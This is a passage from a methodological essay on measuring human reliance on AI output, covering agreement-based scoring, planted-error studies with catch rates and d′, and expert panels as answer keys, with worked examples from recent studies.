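Scoring people by how much they agree works only if they agree because each has learned something about the truth. If they all consult the same AI, they can agree without learning anything beyond its answer.

Suppose the evidence supports a forecast of 20%, and people in both groups start there. The AI mistakenly says 60%, and everyone in the other group moves halfway towards it, so their median becomes 40%. Under reciprocal scoring, the advice appears to deserve a weight of (40 − 20) ÷ (60 − 20) = 0.5. A person who moves to 40% gets a perfect score, while one who stays at 20% loses money. If the other group had copied the AI's forecast, the deserved weight would have been 1. The formula measures only how much the other group relied on the AI, so a person earns most by relying on it to the same degree.

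Peer prediction has the same problem. If both people in the technology example copy an AI that says "no" to 80 questions and "yes" to 20, they agree every time. Their score is 100 − 68 = 32 points, twice what they earned by thinking for themselves, no matter how many of the AI's answers are wrong. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that when people can coordinate on something easy to observe, such as an essay's length, no general-purpose scoring rule based only on their reports can guarantee that honest effort earns the highest score.

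Using different AI models may not help much, because their forecasts are often similar. Shared outcomes inflated the error correlation that Spiro measured. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing the forecasts themselves, using 113 questions and newer models. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar forecasts, while Grok 4 and a specially trained model differed more. Removing Grok 4 from the best combination of models lowered its score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because other models could replace them. Two good models may agree because they are both right, but scores based on agreement would still reward people for copying them without checking.

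It is less clear how far AI errors have spread to human crowds. Spiro's test detected no clear AI influence, but it compared Metaculus forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after 1 February 2023. Few forecasters may have been using ChatGPT so soon after its launch, so the result is weak evidence about crowds in 2026. Metaculus also reports a median, which may barely move if only a minority copies an AI. Other groups may rely on AI more. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate that up to 40% of workers on one crowdsourcing platform used language models for a summarising task.

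### Remedies and their costs

Keeping the groups apart is not enough to prevent shared errors. *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (2025) points out that forecasters who submit their answers privately cannot copy each other, but they can still make the same error if they all used the same model.

The simplest remedy is to score people against a group that has no access to AI. In the example above, that group's median would stay at 20%, and the AI's mistaken advice would correctly appear to deserve no weight. But researchers have to supervise the group or trust it not to use AI, and the group's forecasts may be worse than the AI's, as they were in Ming's trial. If the AI's 60% in the example had been right, people who sensibly followed it would have looked over-reliant.

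People who don't use AI may also share its errors, because models learn from what people write. Spiro found that before ChatGPT's launch, human forecasters tended to overestimate the chance of events on the same subjects that models did. The correlation was 0.87, but it covered only five subjects and narrowly missed statistical significance. Researchers can score people against one group with AI and one without, and doubt any conclusion that depends on which group they use.

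Zhang and colleagues propose a different remedy, crediting people only for agreement that the AI's answers cannot explain. The researcher asks the AI the same questions and calculates the peer-prediction score separately for the questions it answered "yes" and those it answered "no". In the technology example, suppose the two people who thought for themselves both said "no" to 68 of the 80 questions the AI answered "no", and both said "yes" to 4. Of the 20 questions the AI answered "yes", they both said "no" to 4 and both said "yes" to 8.

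| What both people do | Simple agreement | Peer-prediction score | Score after allowing for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think about each question | 84% | 16 | 8 |
| Always answer "no" | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Copy the AI | 100% | 32 | 0 |

With this adjustment, people no longer gain by copying the AI. Zhang and colleagues tested the method by adding simulated cheaters to real data in which people had ranked AI responses. When some of the cheaters copied GPT-4, the adjusted score ranked a real worker above a cheater 85% of the time, compared with 70% for the ordinary peer-prediction score. The method works best when the researcher uses the same model as the participants, but it may be hard to find out which model they used. It also gives zero to someone who carefully checks every AI answer and correctly accepts them all. The adjusted score therefore measures whether people contribute anything beyond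 the AI, not whether they rely on it appropriately.

Gao and colleagues recommend spot checks, in which the researcher obtains trusted answers to a random sample of questions, pays people for matching them, and pays a fixed amount for the rest. Participants must not know in advance which questions the researcher will check. For all the peer prediction methods they examined, using peer prediction on the unchecked questions instead of a fixed payment increased the number of checks needed to make honest effort the best choice. Lehmann gives the example of asking people whether ten published studies would hold up if repeated. Honest answers pay best as long as there is some chance that a team will repeat at least one of the studies.

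The less often a researcher checks answers, the larger the bonus for a match must be to make careful work worthwhile. Suppose careful work on a question costs a participant $5 worth of time and raises their chance of matching the trusted answer from 70% to 90%. If the researcher checks half the questions, the bonus must exceed 5 ÷ (0.5 × 0.2) = $50 per match. If the researcher checks one in ten, it must exceed $250. The average payout is at least $22.50 per question either way, so checking less often saves money on trusted answers but not on bonuses. Spot checks suit questions whose answers are expensive to find, but they can't be used for questions with no trusted answer, such as how many people pandemics will kill over the next century.

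## Planting known errors

On long tasks, trusted answers are often too expensive to buy in large numbers. Researchers can avoid much of that cost by planting mistakes in the AI's output, because they then know where those mistakes are. This method works for code, reports and data analyses, where experts can agree that a particular edit makes the output wrong. It does not work for the final number in a forecast, and it works badly where specialists disagree.

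### Preparing the test

A planted-error study has six steps:

1. Collect AI outputs that appear to be sound, and have someone check them.
2. Decide which kinds of error to plant and how serious each should be.
3. Edit some of the outputs, recording where each error is and why it is wrong.
4. Ask another expert to confirm that each edit really makes the output wrong.
5. Mix the edited outputs with untouched ones and ask participants to review them all.
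6. Calculate the catch rate, the share of planted errors that people flag, and the false-alarm rate, the share of untouched outputs that they flag.

A low catch rate suggests over-reliance, and a high false-alarm rate suggests under-reliance. It helps to prepare every output with and without a planted error and show each version to half the participants. Otherwise, the outputs chosen for planted errors may attract more flags because they were already harder to read.

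Planting also saves time when the AI rarely makes serious mistakes. If 2% of its outputs contain one, researchers would have to examine about 5,000 outputs and recognise every mistake to collect 100 natural examples. With planting, 200 outputs are enough.

### Telling good output from bad

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) used planted errors to test how experts respond to an AI system that scores teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each score, and could change their own. The researchers had changed 34 of the AI's 120 scores by at least two points. They dropped eight of these from the analysis because experts disagreed about the right score or because nobody could have spotted the error from the video alone.

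The experts flagged 44% of the remaining 26 planted errors and 10% of the AI's correct scores, if an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 counts as a flag.

A catch rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because a person who flagged everything would catch every error. The discrimination index d′ combines the two:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 10% becomes −1.28. For the experts, d′ is −0.15 − (−1.28) = 1.13. A d′ of 0 would mean they flagged wrong and right scores equally often. Someone who flagged more readily could catch 70% of errors, raise false alarms on 27% of correct scores, and still have the same d′. The index therefore measures how well people tell good output from bad, separately from how willing they are to object.

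It does so by assuming that people's doubts about right and wrong outputs follow two normal curves of equal width. That assumption fits these data reasonably well, since it implies that a planted error should get a lower agreement rating than a correct score 79% of the time, and Dong and colleagues measured 77%.

The result depends heavily on the size of the errors. Experts caught 29% of the scores that the researchers had moved by two points, 41% of those moved by three and 55% of those moved by four. With the same false-alarm rate, these give d′ values of 0.73, 1.05 and 1.41. Judged by d′, the experts would have seemed almost twice as good at catching errors if the researchers had planted only the largest errors instead of only the smallest. Studies should therefore report results for each size of error.

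Flagging an error is also different from acting on it. The experts changed their own scores 17% of the time when the AI was right and 21% of the time when its score was a planted error. Dong and colleagues conclude that people often recognise bad output without revising their ratings, but an expert who rejects a wrong score has no reason to revise. The direction of the revisions is therefore more informative than their number. Of the revisions that followed planted errors, 17% moved towards the planted score and away from the right one. The experts scored the videos before seeing the AI's scores, which may have reduced their over-reliance.

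The answer key was weak, because a single researcher decided the correct scores after reading the AI's comments. The 77% figure barely changed when the researchers used averages of the experts' original scores instead. But the figure still comes from only 12 videos, and the experts agreed only moderately in their original scores.

### When errors are rare

About a quarter of the AI scores in that analysis were planted errors, which is far more than a good AI system would make. Suppose the same experts reviewed 10,000 outputs, of which 2% were wrong. They would flag 88 of the 200 wrong outputs and 980 of the 9,800 correct ones. About 8% of those 1,068 flags would be right, compared with roughly 59% in the study.

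People who raise so many false alarms would probably start to flag less. If their d′ stayed the same and they became strict enough that one in eight of their flags was correct, they would miss three quarters of the errors.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found a change of this kind among radiologists. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service. This raised the share of cancer cases from about 0.3% to only about 1%. Later, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 cases in one session, knowing it was an experiment. They missed 12% of the cancers, whereas the service had missed 30% of them in ordinary work. Seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed were found by all six radiologists.

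False alarms were somewhat less common in ordinary work (20%) than in the experiment (27%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Evans and colleagues say that rarity usually changes people's willingness to report something but has little effect on their ability to see it. Based on their figures, d′, a measure of that ability, was about 1.4 in ordinary work and 1.8 in the experiment, so ability may have fallen too, but with 50 cancers that difference could easily be chance. The two settings also differed in more than how common cancer was. They argue that motivation cannot explain the result, because radiologists should try harder for real patients.

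Tiredness and wandering attention explain less here than in older research on vigilance. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that people in those experiments watched for signals that soon disappeared, while a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. Like the radiologist, a person reviewing AI output decides when to move on and can stop looking too soon.

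It can be sensible to stop checking early. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates when checking is worth the time. Suppose a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find an error that is present and ten minutes to repair it, and missing it would create 600 minutes of work. Checking is worthwhile only if more than 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%, of outputs are wrong. A reviewer who reads carefully in a study with 25% errors, and barely looks at work with 0.5%, may be making the right choice both times. The study would then be misleading about how carefully that person usually checks.

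Reviewers' beliefs about the error rate can matter as much as the rate itself. Lijo showed this with an AI reviewer that checked company briefs containing nine figures each. The reviewer let no wrong figures through when told the true error rate. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. People may respond differently, but a human study could also keep the planted errors the same and change only what it tells participants about the AI's record.

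Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if pay depends only on whether final answers are right, the pay needed to keep people checking grows without limit as the AI improves. This happens because careful work hardly changes a person's chance of earning the bonus when the AI is nearly always right.

In their simplest model, a worker chooses an effort level between 0 and 1 and catches that share of the AI's errors. If full effort costs the worker 50 cents per task, and the cost rises with the square of effort, a bonus for each correct answer produces:

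effort = AI error rate × bonus in dollars

An effort of 0.8 requires a bonus of $8 per correct answer when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and $80 when it is wrong 1% of the time. Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in a known share of tasks and paying a bonus only for catching those. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error and each catch pays $16, effort is 0.05 × 16 = 0.8 however accurate the AI is. The bonuses cost an average of 64 cents per task. The scheme assumes that workers know the payment rule and cannot recognise planted tasks. The researchers tested it with simulated workers. A study that pays people this way measures how well they can check when they are paid to catch errors, which may be much better than they check at work.

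Researchers can't easily study errors that are both rare and numerous, so a practical compromise is to run the test at two or three error rates, such as 25%, 10% and 3%. If the catch rate falls steeply as errors become rarer, the result at 25% is a poor guide to ordinary work.

### Choosing the errors

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best single system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that no system caught were all deletions. In one paper, for example, Litvak removed the statements about whether the authors had registered their plans in advance and reported every measure and exclusion, and no reviewer asked about either.

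The combined systems caught every statement Litvak altered and missed only deletions. His first set of errors was so easy that the models found nearly all of them, and he needed several attempts to make the test hard enough. A catch rate therefore depends on the choice of errors as well as the reviewer's skill. The experiment had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show how many of these errors people would catch. But it suggests that a human study should include omissions, because a reader can notice one only by knowing what should be there.

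An earlier project shows how researchers can make planted errors harder to find. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into Python code that ChatGPT had written. The programmers described each bug as if they had found it during a review. They also ran an AI critic, a model that writes criticisms of code, and tried to choose bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts.

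The AI critics caught many more of the planted bugs than human reviewers, who spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. People working with a critic wrote more thorough reviews than people alone and reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic alone. The models were from the GPT-4 era and the pieces of code were short, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Later tests, including Litvak's, give AI reviewers whole research papers.

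How researchers choose bugs still matters in studies of people helped by an AI critic. If they keep only errors that the critic tends to miss, they will underestimate how much it helps with ordinary errors.

McAleese and colleagues also compared planted bugs with natural ones that people had found in ChatGPT's code. The planted bugs were harder for people to spot and more serious on average. But the natural bugs were easier to spot partly because the comparison included only those that someone had already found. Natural bugs that everyone had missed could be harder to spot than either group.

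### Errors that authors later corrected

Another way to get realistic errors is to use mistakes that authors have corrected in their own papers. The K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models did this for MathErrataBench, a test described in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The team listed 717 problems in 200 mathematics preprints, mostly in numerical analysis, and identified most of the problems from corrections in later versions. They chose this method because inserted errors can be kinds that would not arise in practice.

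| Kind of problem | Number | Share found by the average model |
|---|---|---|
| A step in a proof fails | 210 | 53% |
| A required condition is missing or violated | 173 | 44% |
| The text claims more than the mathematics shows | 131 | 35% |
| A theorem claims more than its proof shows | 93 | 55% |
| An algorithm is faulty | 75 | 36% |
| Another statement is false | 35 | 32% |

The average model found 45% of all the problems. That figure would have been 53% if the test had contained only failed proof steps, and 35% if it had contained only exaggerated claims in the text. Nearly a third of the problems were exaggerations of some kind, and a researcher who thinks of errors as wrong numbers or broken logic might not plant any. Lists of real corrections can help researchers decide how many errors of each kind to include.

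The best model, GPT-6 Astra, found 77% of the problems, and all 11 models together found 90%. These figures are close to Litvak's 71% and 93%, but the two tests used different models, subjects and kinds of error, so the similarity does not prove that planted errors are realistic. Neither test penalised false alarms. This gave GPT-6 Astra an advantage, because it reported about 15 problems per paper while the other models reported between two and seven.

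Researchers could use corrected papers in a reliance study by showing half the participants the original version and half the corrected one. The correction provides a matched, sounder version without any editing. But participants could find the correction online, and an AI assistant may have seen it in training. The sample would also include only errors that somebody noticed.

Human authors' mistakes may also differ from AI mistakes. Reusing errors the AI has actually made gives a closer match. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports how people used AI answers on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. Seeing its leading answers raised people's accuracy well above their unaided level on the 46 questions it got right, and made no meaningful difference on the 76 it got wrong. Researchers can only run such a study on questions with known answers, where people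 have already found some of the AI's mistakes.

Planting errors is hardest when a system knows more than the people testing it, because it may make mistakes that no person would think to plant. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert subtle errors like those that models make naturally, but people would still have to confirm that each edit was wrong.

### Estimating the errors that remain

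Planted errors can also help estimate how many natural errors a reviewer missed. This method, known as error seeding, comes from software testing. It assumes that people catch natural errors as often as planted ones:

estimated natural errors = natural errors found ÷ catch rate for planted errors

Suppose researchers plant 20 errors in a large code change. A reviewer catches 12 of them, or 60%, and also finds nine errors that nobody planted. The estimated number of natural errors is 9 ÷ 0.6 = 15, so the reviewer probably missed about six. Researchers have to confirm that the nine are real, but they do not have to search the whole change for the others. This is useful for a reliance study because it estimates the rate of over-reliance on the AI's own mistakes (6 of 15, or 40%) without a complete answer key.

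If the reviewer catches natural errors only half as often as planted ones, the catch rate for natural errors is 30%, and the estimate becomes 9 ÷ 0.3 = 30 errors, of which the reviewer missed 21. The reviewer's results would look the same in both cases. To tell which case is true, researchers would need specialists to search part of the code exhaustively and count the errors the reviewer missed there.

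Planting only a few errors also makes the estimate uncertain. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors could have a true catch rate between about 36% and 81%. Even if natural and planted errors are equally easy to find, the estimated total of natural errors could be as low as 11 or as high as 25.

Litvak suggests making the calculation separately for each kind of error. Suppose the planted errors in the example were ten wrong figures, of which the reviewer caught nine, and ten omissions, of which the reviewer caught three. If the nine natural errors were three wrong figures and six omissions, the estimate is 3 ÷ 0.9 + 6 ÷ 0.3, or about 23 errors instead of 15. Litvak notes that the method fails for any kind of error with a catch rate of zero. A reviewer who never notices a certain kind of omission will find no natural examples of it, however many the code contains.

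### When the starting material is unsound

Output with no planted errors may still contain mistakes. *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI-based check of published AI research, reports an average of 4.7 objective mistakes per paper, which suggests how common they can be even in finished work. When a participant flags a real mistake in an output that researchers believed was sound, the researchers count it as a false alarm.

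Suppose people catch 44% of errors and flag 5% of sound outputs, but 20% of the outputs with no planted error contain a natural one, which people catch equally often. Counting those catches as false alarms raises the measured false-alarm rate to 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 44% = 12.8%. This lowers d′ from 1.49 to about 0.98, so reviewers appear much worse at telling errors from sound outputs than they are.

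Starting material can still contain errors after people have approved it. All 12 experts in the EduPanel study accepted a video explanation that placed DNA replication at the wrong stage of cell division, an error the AI pointed out. McAleese and colleagues found a similar problem in ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When their AI critic reported a problem in an answer, they showed the criticism to a second reviewer, who agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. In a separate test without criticisms, second reviewers rated "flawless" answers that low only 6% of the time.

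The easiest remedy is to investigate flags after the study. Specialists examine each flag on an untouched output without knowing who raised it. If the output proves faulty, researchers exclude it from the false-alarm calculation. The specialists should also examine a random sample of the untouched outputs that nobody flagged.

Litvak did not check the ten original papers in this way. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on them and caught 71 planted errors, but nobody knows how many of the other comments were right. His results therefore give a catch rate but no false-alarm rate, so d′ cannot be calculated for any of the systems.

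### Participants who suspect a test

People who realise that researchers have planted errors may check the output more carefully than they normally would. Dong and colleagues told their experts that the AI could be wrong and that they should verify its scores, but did not mention that any scores had been changed.

A general warning that an AI can make mistakes may have little effect. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of people facing wrong AI answers. In one study, medical students who saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes followed its diagnostic advice about as much as students who did not. Telling people where a system tends to fail was more promising, so researchers should avoid revealing which kinds of error they have planted. Blanchard and colleagues also recommend measuring doubt, checking and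 reliance separately.

Participants can also recognise planted errors from how they look. An edited sentence may differ in style from the text around it, or every document may contain exactly one error. McAleese and colleagues trained models to tell edited code from unedited code, and this was difficult for small models, which suggests that the edits left few obvious traces. In human studies, researchers can ask a separate group to guess which outputs were edited, giving them too little time to check the content. If the group guesses better than chance, the edits are too conspicuous.

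A few correct answers at the start can make a simulated system more believable, but they also encourage reliance. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Despite the frequent errors, the radiologists evidently did not become suspicious enough to avoid being misled. The opening run of correct suggestions may have contributed, so studies that use such a run should vary its length or leave it out for some participants.

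Researchers can measure the effect of suspicion directly by telling a random half of the participants that some outputs contain planted errors. At the end, they should also ask everyone whether and when they suspected planted errors, and explain the deception before people leave.

### Planting errors in live work

Planting errors in people's real work avoids the artificiality of an experiment, but a planted error that escapes can cause real harm. The breast screening study shows how much preparation is necessary. The radiologists had agreed to take part but did not know which cases were tests. Evans and colleagues linked the images to invented names and identification numbers and to suitable medical histories, and kept the cases out of official records. If a radiologist tried to enter a final abnormal report, a notice explained that the case was part of the study. No radiologist reported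 recognising a test case before seeing the notice.

A missed cancer harmed nobody because the patients were fictitious, but a planted bug in a real program is more dangerous. Researchers should keep the code in a separate copy until the bugs are removed, so that no one can release it or build on it. They should also keep a list of the planted bugs where reviewers cannot see it, and remove every bug as soon as the review ends, whether or not the reviewer caught it. Someone outside the study should confirm each removal, because the code containing the bug may have changed during the review.

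In data analysis, planted errors can distort the results even if nobody acts on them. Yin and colleagues leave the planted tasks out of their estimates and give the remaining ones slightly more weight. If researchers plant errors in a random 5% of tasks, each remaining task counts as 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05 tasks. The selection has to be random, because leaving out mostly difficult tasks would make the results look too good.

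Yin and colleagues suggest showing reviewers mistakes that the AI made in the past and people have since corrected, instead of inventing errors. These mistakes look natural, but a team that has used the system for only a few weeks may not have enough of them, and the reviewers who corrected them may remember the answers.

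## Using a panel of experts as the answer key

Planting errors shows whether people catch mistakes that researchers chose, but not whether the AI's own answers were right. If no outcome or record can settle that during a study, researchers can ask several specialists to judge the AI's output and use their combined verdict as the answer key. Specialists make mistakes too, so researchers should design the panel so they can estimate how often its verdicts are wrong.

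### Who sits on the panel and what they see

Panel members should know the particular subject, because general expertise in the field may not be enough. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems on ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. The people who wrote the problems suggested referees, and about 30 specialists graded the 39 proofs the systems produced. One proof misquoted a published result, claiming that something held everywhere when it held only almost everywhere. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have found this error hard to isolate.

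*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI chooses experts. Candidates judge practice cases, some with agreed scores and some ambiguous, and the company looks at how thoroughly they reason rather than whether they reach its own answers. It also picks people with different professional outlooks so that the panel does not represent only one viewpoint.

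The panel should not know which system or person produced an output, or whether participants in the reliance study accepted it. Abouzaid and colleagues replaced the names of the AI systems with random animal names. Panel members also need the output in its original form. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) assess reviews from their own project. They describe an objection that reviewers later withdrew because it was plausible only for an altered version of the paper's formula. Software that extracted text from a PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success.

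Each expert should record a verdict before discussing the output with anyone. Otherwise researchers cannot tell whether later speakers agree with the first expert or are deferring to that person. The referees used by Abouzaid and colleagues worked at the same two-day meeting, where they could ask each other mathematical questions for clarification but were told to make their own judgements. A practice session beforehand helps the experts understand the grading scale, as long as it uses outputs from outside the study.

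### Settling disagreements

Researchers should decide how to combine the verdicts before they see any. Each common rule has a weakness:

| Rule | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Quick, and easy for others to repeat | Outvotes the one expert who noticed a real fault |
| Discussion | An expert can show the others a fault they missed | A confident or senior member may prevail without better evidence |
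| Decision by a senior expert | Produces a verdict on every output | Makes the key one person's opinion on the hardest cases |

Majority voting is especially risky for long outputs because reviewers notice different things. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) examined reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals, and found that a second human reviewer raised only about 26% of the points that the first had raised. Researchers can instead ask each expert to list the faults they find in a long report, then have the other experts check each one.

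Some outputs will remain undecided. Forum AI asks a senior expert to settle ordinary disagreements. When reasonable experts disagree more deeply, it consults a larger group and takes a majority vote if that group cannot agree. This gives every output a label but hides how doubtful some labels are. A reliance study should allow a verdict of "cannot tell" and record the reason. Sienicki and Sienicki use "verification incomplete" for work that a reviewer has not checked deeply enough to judge, and more time may resolve those cases. More time will not help if the experts have finished checking but apply different standards. Researchers should score the undecided outputs both ways, as Baltay and colleagues did with the doubtful X-rays.

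A concrete test for borderline cases can reduce the number of undecided outputs. Abouzaid and colleagues used four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject. When referees were unsure whether an error was minor or major, they asked whether a competent mathematician could fix it without anyone needing to check the correction.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two experts who accept nearly everything will usually agree, even if neither reads the output carefully. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

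kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two experts review the same 100 outputs. They both accept 85, both reject five, and each accept five of the ten they disagree on. They agree on 90%. Since each accepts 90 outputs, chance alone would produce agreement on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

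If the experts had both accepted 45 outputs, both rejected 45 and split on ten, they would again agree on 90%, but kappa would be 0.80. Kappa is therefore hard to compare between a strong AI, whose outputs experts mostly accept, and a weaker one. It helps to also report how often one expert rejects an output that the other rejected. In the first example, each expert rejected ten outputs, and the other rejected only five of those ten. The key is therefore unreliable for the outputs that determine over-reliance, even though the experts agree 90% of the time.

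Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two people who assign categories. Krippendorff's alpha works on the same principle but allows more raters, missing ratings and ordered scales. By a common convention, an alpha of at least 0.80 is good and one below 0.67 is too low to support conclusions.

### Inferring the answers from the votes

Neither measure shows who is right when experts disagree. A latent-class model estimates the right answers and each expert's error rates together, using only the pattern of votes. "Latent" refers to the hidden fact of whether each output is good or bad. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published the standard version in 1979. It works like this:

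1. Take the majority vote as a provisional answer for each output.
2. Use those answers to estimate how often each expert accepts good outputs and how often they accept bad ones.
3. Recalculate the probability that each output is good, giving more weight to experts with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For the third step, the model multiplies the overall share of good outputs by the probability that each expert would vote as they did if the output were good. It then does the same for bad outputs and compares the two results. Suppose 70% of outputs are good. Expert A accepts 95% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones, while B and C each accept 70% of good outputs and 40% of bad ones. A rejects an output, and B and C accept it:

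- If it is good: 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.017
- If it is bad: 0.3 × 0.90 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.043

The probability that the output is good is 0.017 ÷ (0.017 + 0.043), or about 28%. A majority vote would have accepted it.

The method needs at least three experts. Two experts' votes can combine in four ways, and the frequencies of those combinations give three independent numbers. But the model has five unknowns: the share of good outputs and, for each expert, the rates of accepting good and bad outputs. With three experts, there are seven numbers for seven unknowns, so none are left to test the model's assumptions. With four, there are 15 numbers for nine unknowns, so researchers can check whether the model fits.

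The experts also need to judge many of the same outputs. In Abouzaid and colleagues' study, each problem had its own three referees and at most four proofs, far too few to estimate any referee's error rates.

### When experts make the same mistake

The model assumes that experts make their mistakes independently, but experts who trained together or learned from the same textbooks may make the same mistakes. Suppose three experts review 1,000 outputs, of which 300 are faulty. Of the faulty outputs, 100 have a kind of fault that none of the experts knows about, so all three experts accept them. On the other 900 outputs, each expert is right 90% of the time, independently of the others.

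The model treats the 100 unanimous acceptances as good outputs. It estimates that about 80% of outputs are good, when the true share is 70%. It also estimates that each expert accepts about 10% of faulty outputs, when the true rate is 40%. With this answer key, over-reliance on those 100 outputs goes undetected. Adding more experts with the same gap in their knowledge would only make the model more confident.

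Researchers can check how much the verdicts depend on who sits on the panel by having a second panel judge the same outputs. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees reviewed the same submissions. One committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. But a second panel can repeat the first panel's mistakes, and to detect those, researchers need outputs whose quality they know from another source.

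### Referees of AI proofs

In Abouzaid and colleagues' study, 17 of the 39 proofs passed, meaning the editors rated them essentially flawless or asked only for minor revisions. The editors' written summaries make the referees' recommendations clear for 24 proofs. The referees agreed on 22 of these and split on two (8%). Both splits were between neighbouring grades, and neither affected whether the proof passed. The other 15 summaries are mainly about the mathematics and may leave out further splits, so the rate for all 39 could be higher.

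Mathematicians can agree this often because one of them can usually point to the step that fails. In one proof, the AI cited an earlier paper for a theorem that was exactly what it had to prove, but the paper contained no such theorem. All three referees noticed. Discussion at the meeting may also have brought some referees' judgments closer together.

Even when referees agree, a single grade can combine several judgements. All three referees of another proof asked for minor revisions because it did not cite earlier work that used similar arguments, but they did not reject its mathematics. Whether accepting that proof counts as over-reliance on the AI depends on whether the study is about mathematical correctness or readiness for publication.

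The project's next round avoided this problem by grading correctness, exposition and attribution separately. First Proof (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten new problems, but only four of its solutions had adequate citations. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that a solution could count as correct despite small, easily fixed errors. It also warns against pooling the two rounds into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

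### Experts who apply different standards

More checking cannot settle a disagreement about what a good answer is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health problems. After a 90-minute practice session, each psychiatrist rated every response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy and correctness, without knowing which of four models had written it.

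Agreement was poor on all eight qualities. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between responses, ranged from 9% to 30%. Values below 40% usually count as poor. It was lowest for boundaries, meaning how clearly a response acknowledged the limits of an AI. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.20, which means the experts agreed less than they would by chance.

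The psychiatrists disagreed because they applied different standards, not because they were careless. One gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 for boundaries. Another gave 170 responses a 4, including 163 that the first gave a 2. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said a response had to remind users explicitly that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The other was satisfied if the response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

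Averaging a 2 and a 4 gives a 3, which represents neither psychiatrist's view. A majority vote would let the third psychiatrist decide. Jafari and colleagues argue that forcing the three to agree would risk a false consensus, because one would have to abandon a defensible clinical philosophy.

Their evidence comes from only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States. Each rated every response once, so the study did not measure how consistently each would rate the same response twice. A more explicit rule might also have reduced the disagreement. Goldfarb and colleagues revised their written standards until experts could apply them consistently, and two experts who then judged the quality of news sources reached alphas of 0.83 and 0.69 on two measures. But a rule that required an explicit reminder would impose the stricter psychiatrist's standard, and the others could apply it consistently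 without believing that it identified good responses.

A reliance study can score participants against each expert's standard instead of choosing one. Suppose a trainee counsellor approves an AI response that recommends seeing a doctor without saying it comes from an AI. This is appropriate reliance by one psychiatrist's standard and over-reliance by another's. The psychiatrists' disagreement does not undermine a finding that a training course reduces over-reliance if the finding holds under all three of their standards. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to describe their approach before they start rating, so that researchers don't have to reconstruct it afterwards.

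### Correcting for the panel's mistakes

Researchers can measure a panel's error rates directly by giving it some outputs of known quality. In a study METR reported in March 2026, four maintainers (the people who decide which changes enter a software project) reviewed 296 AI-written code changes for three open-source projects. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes, mixed in with the others, that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know who had written each change, and they accepted only 68% of the human-written ones.

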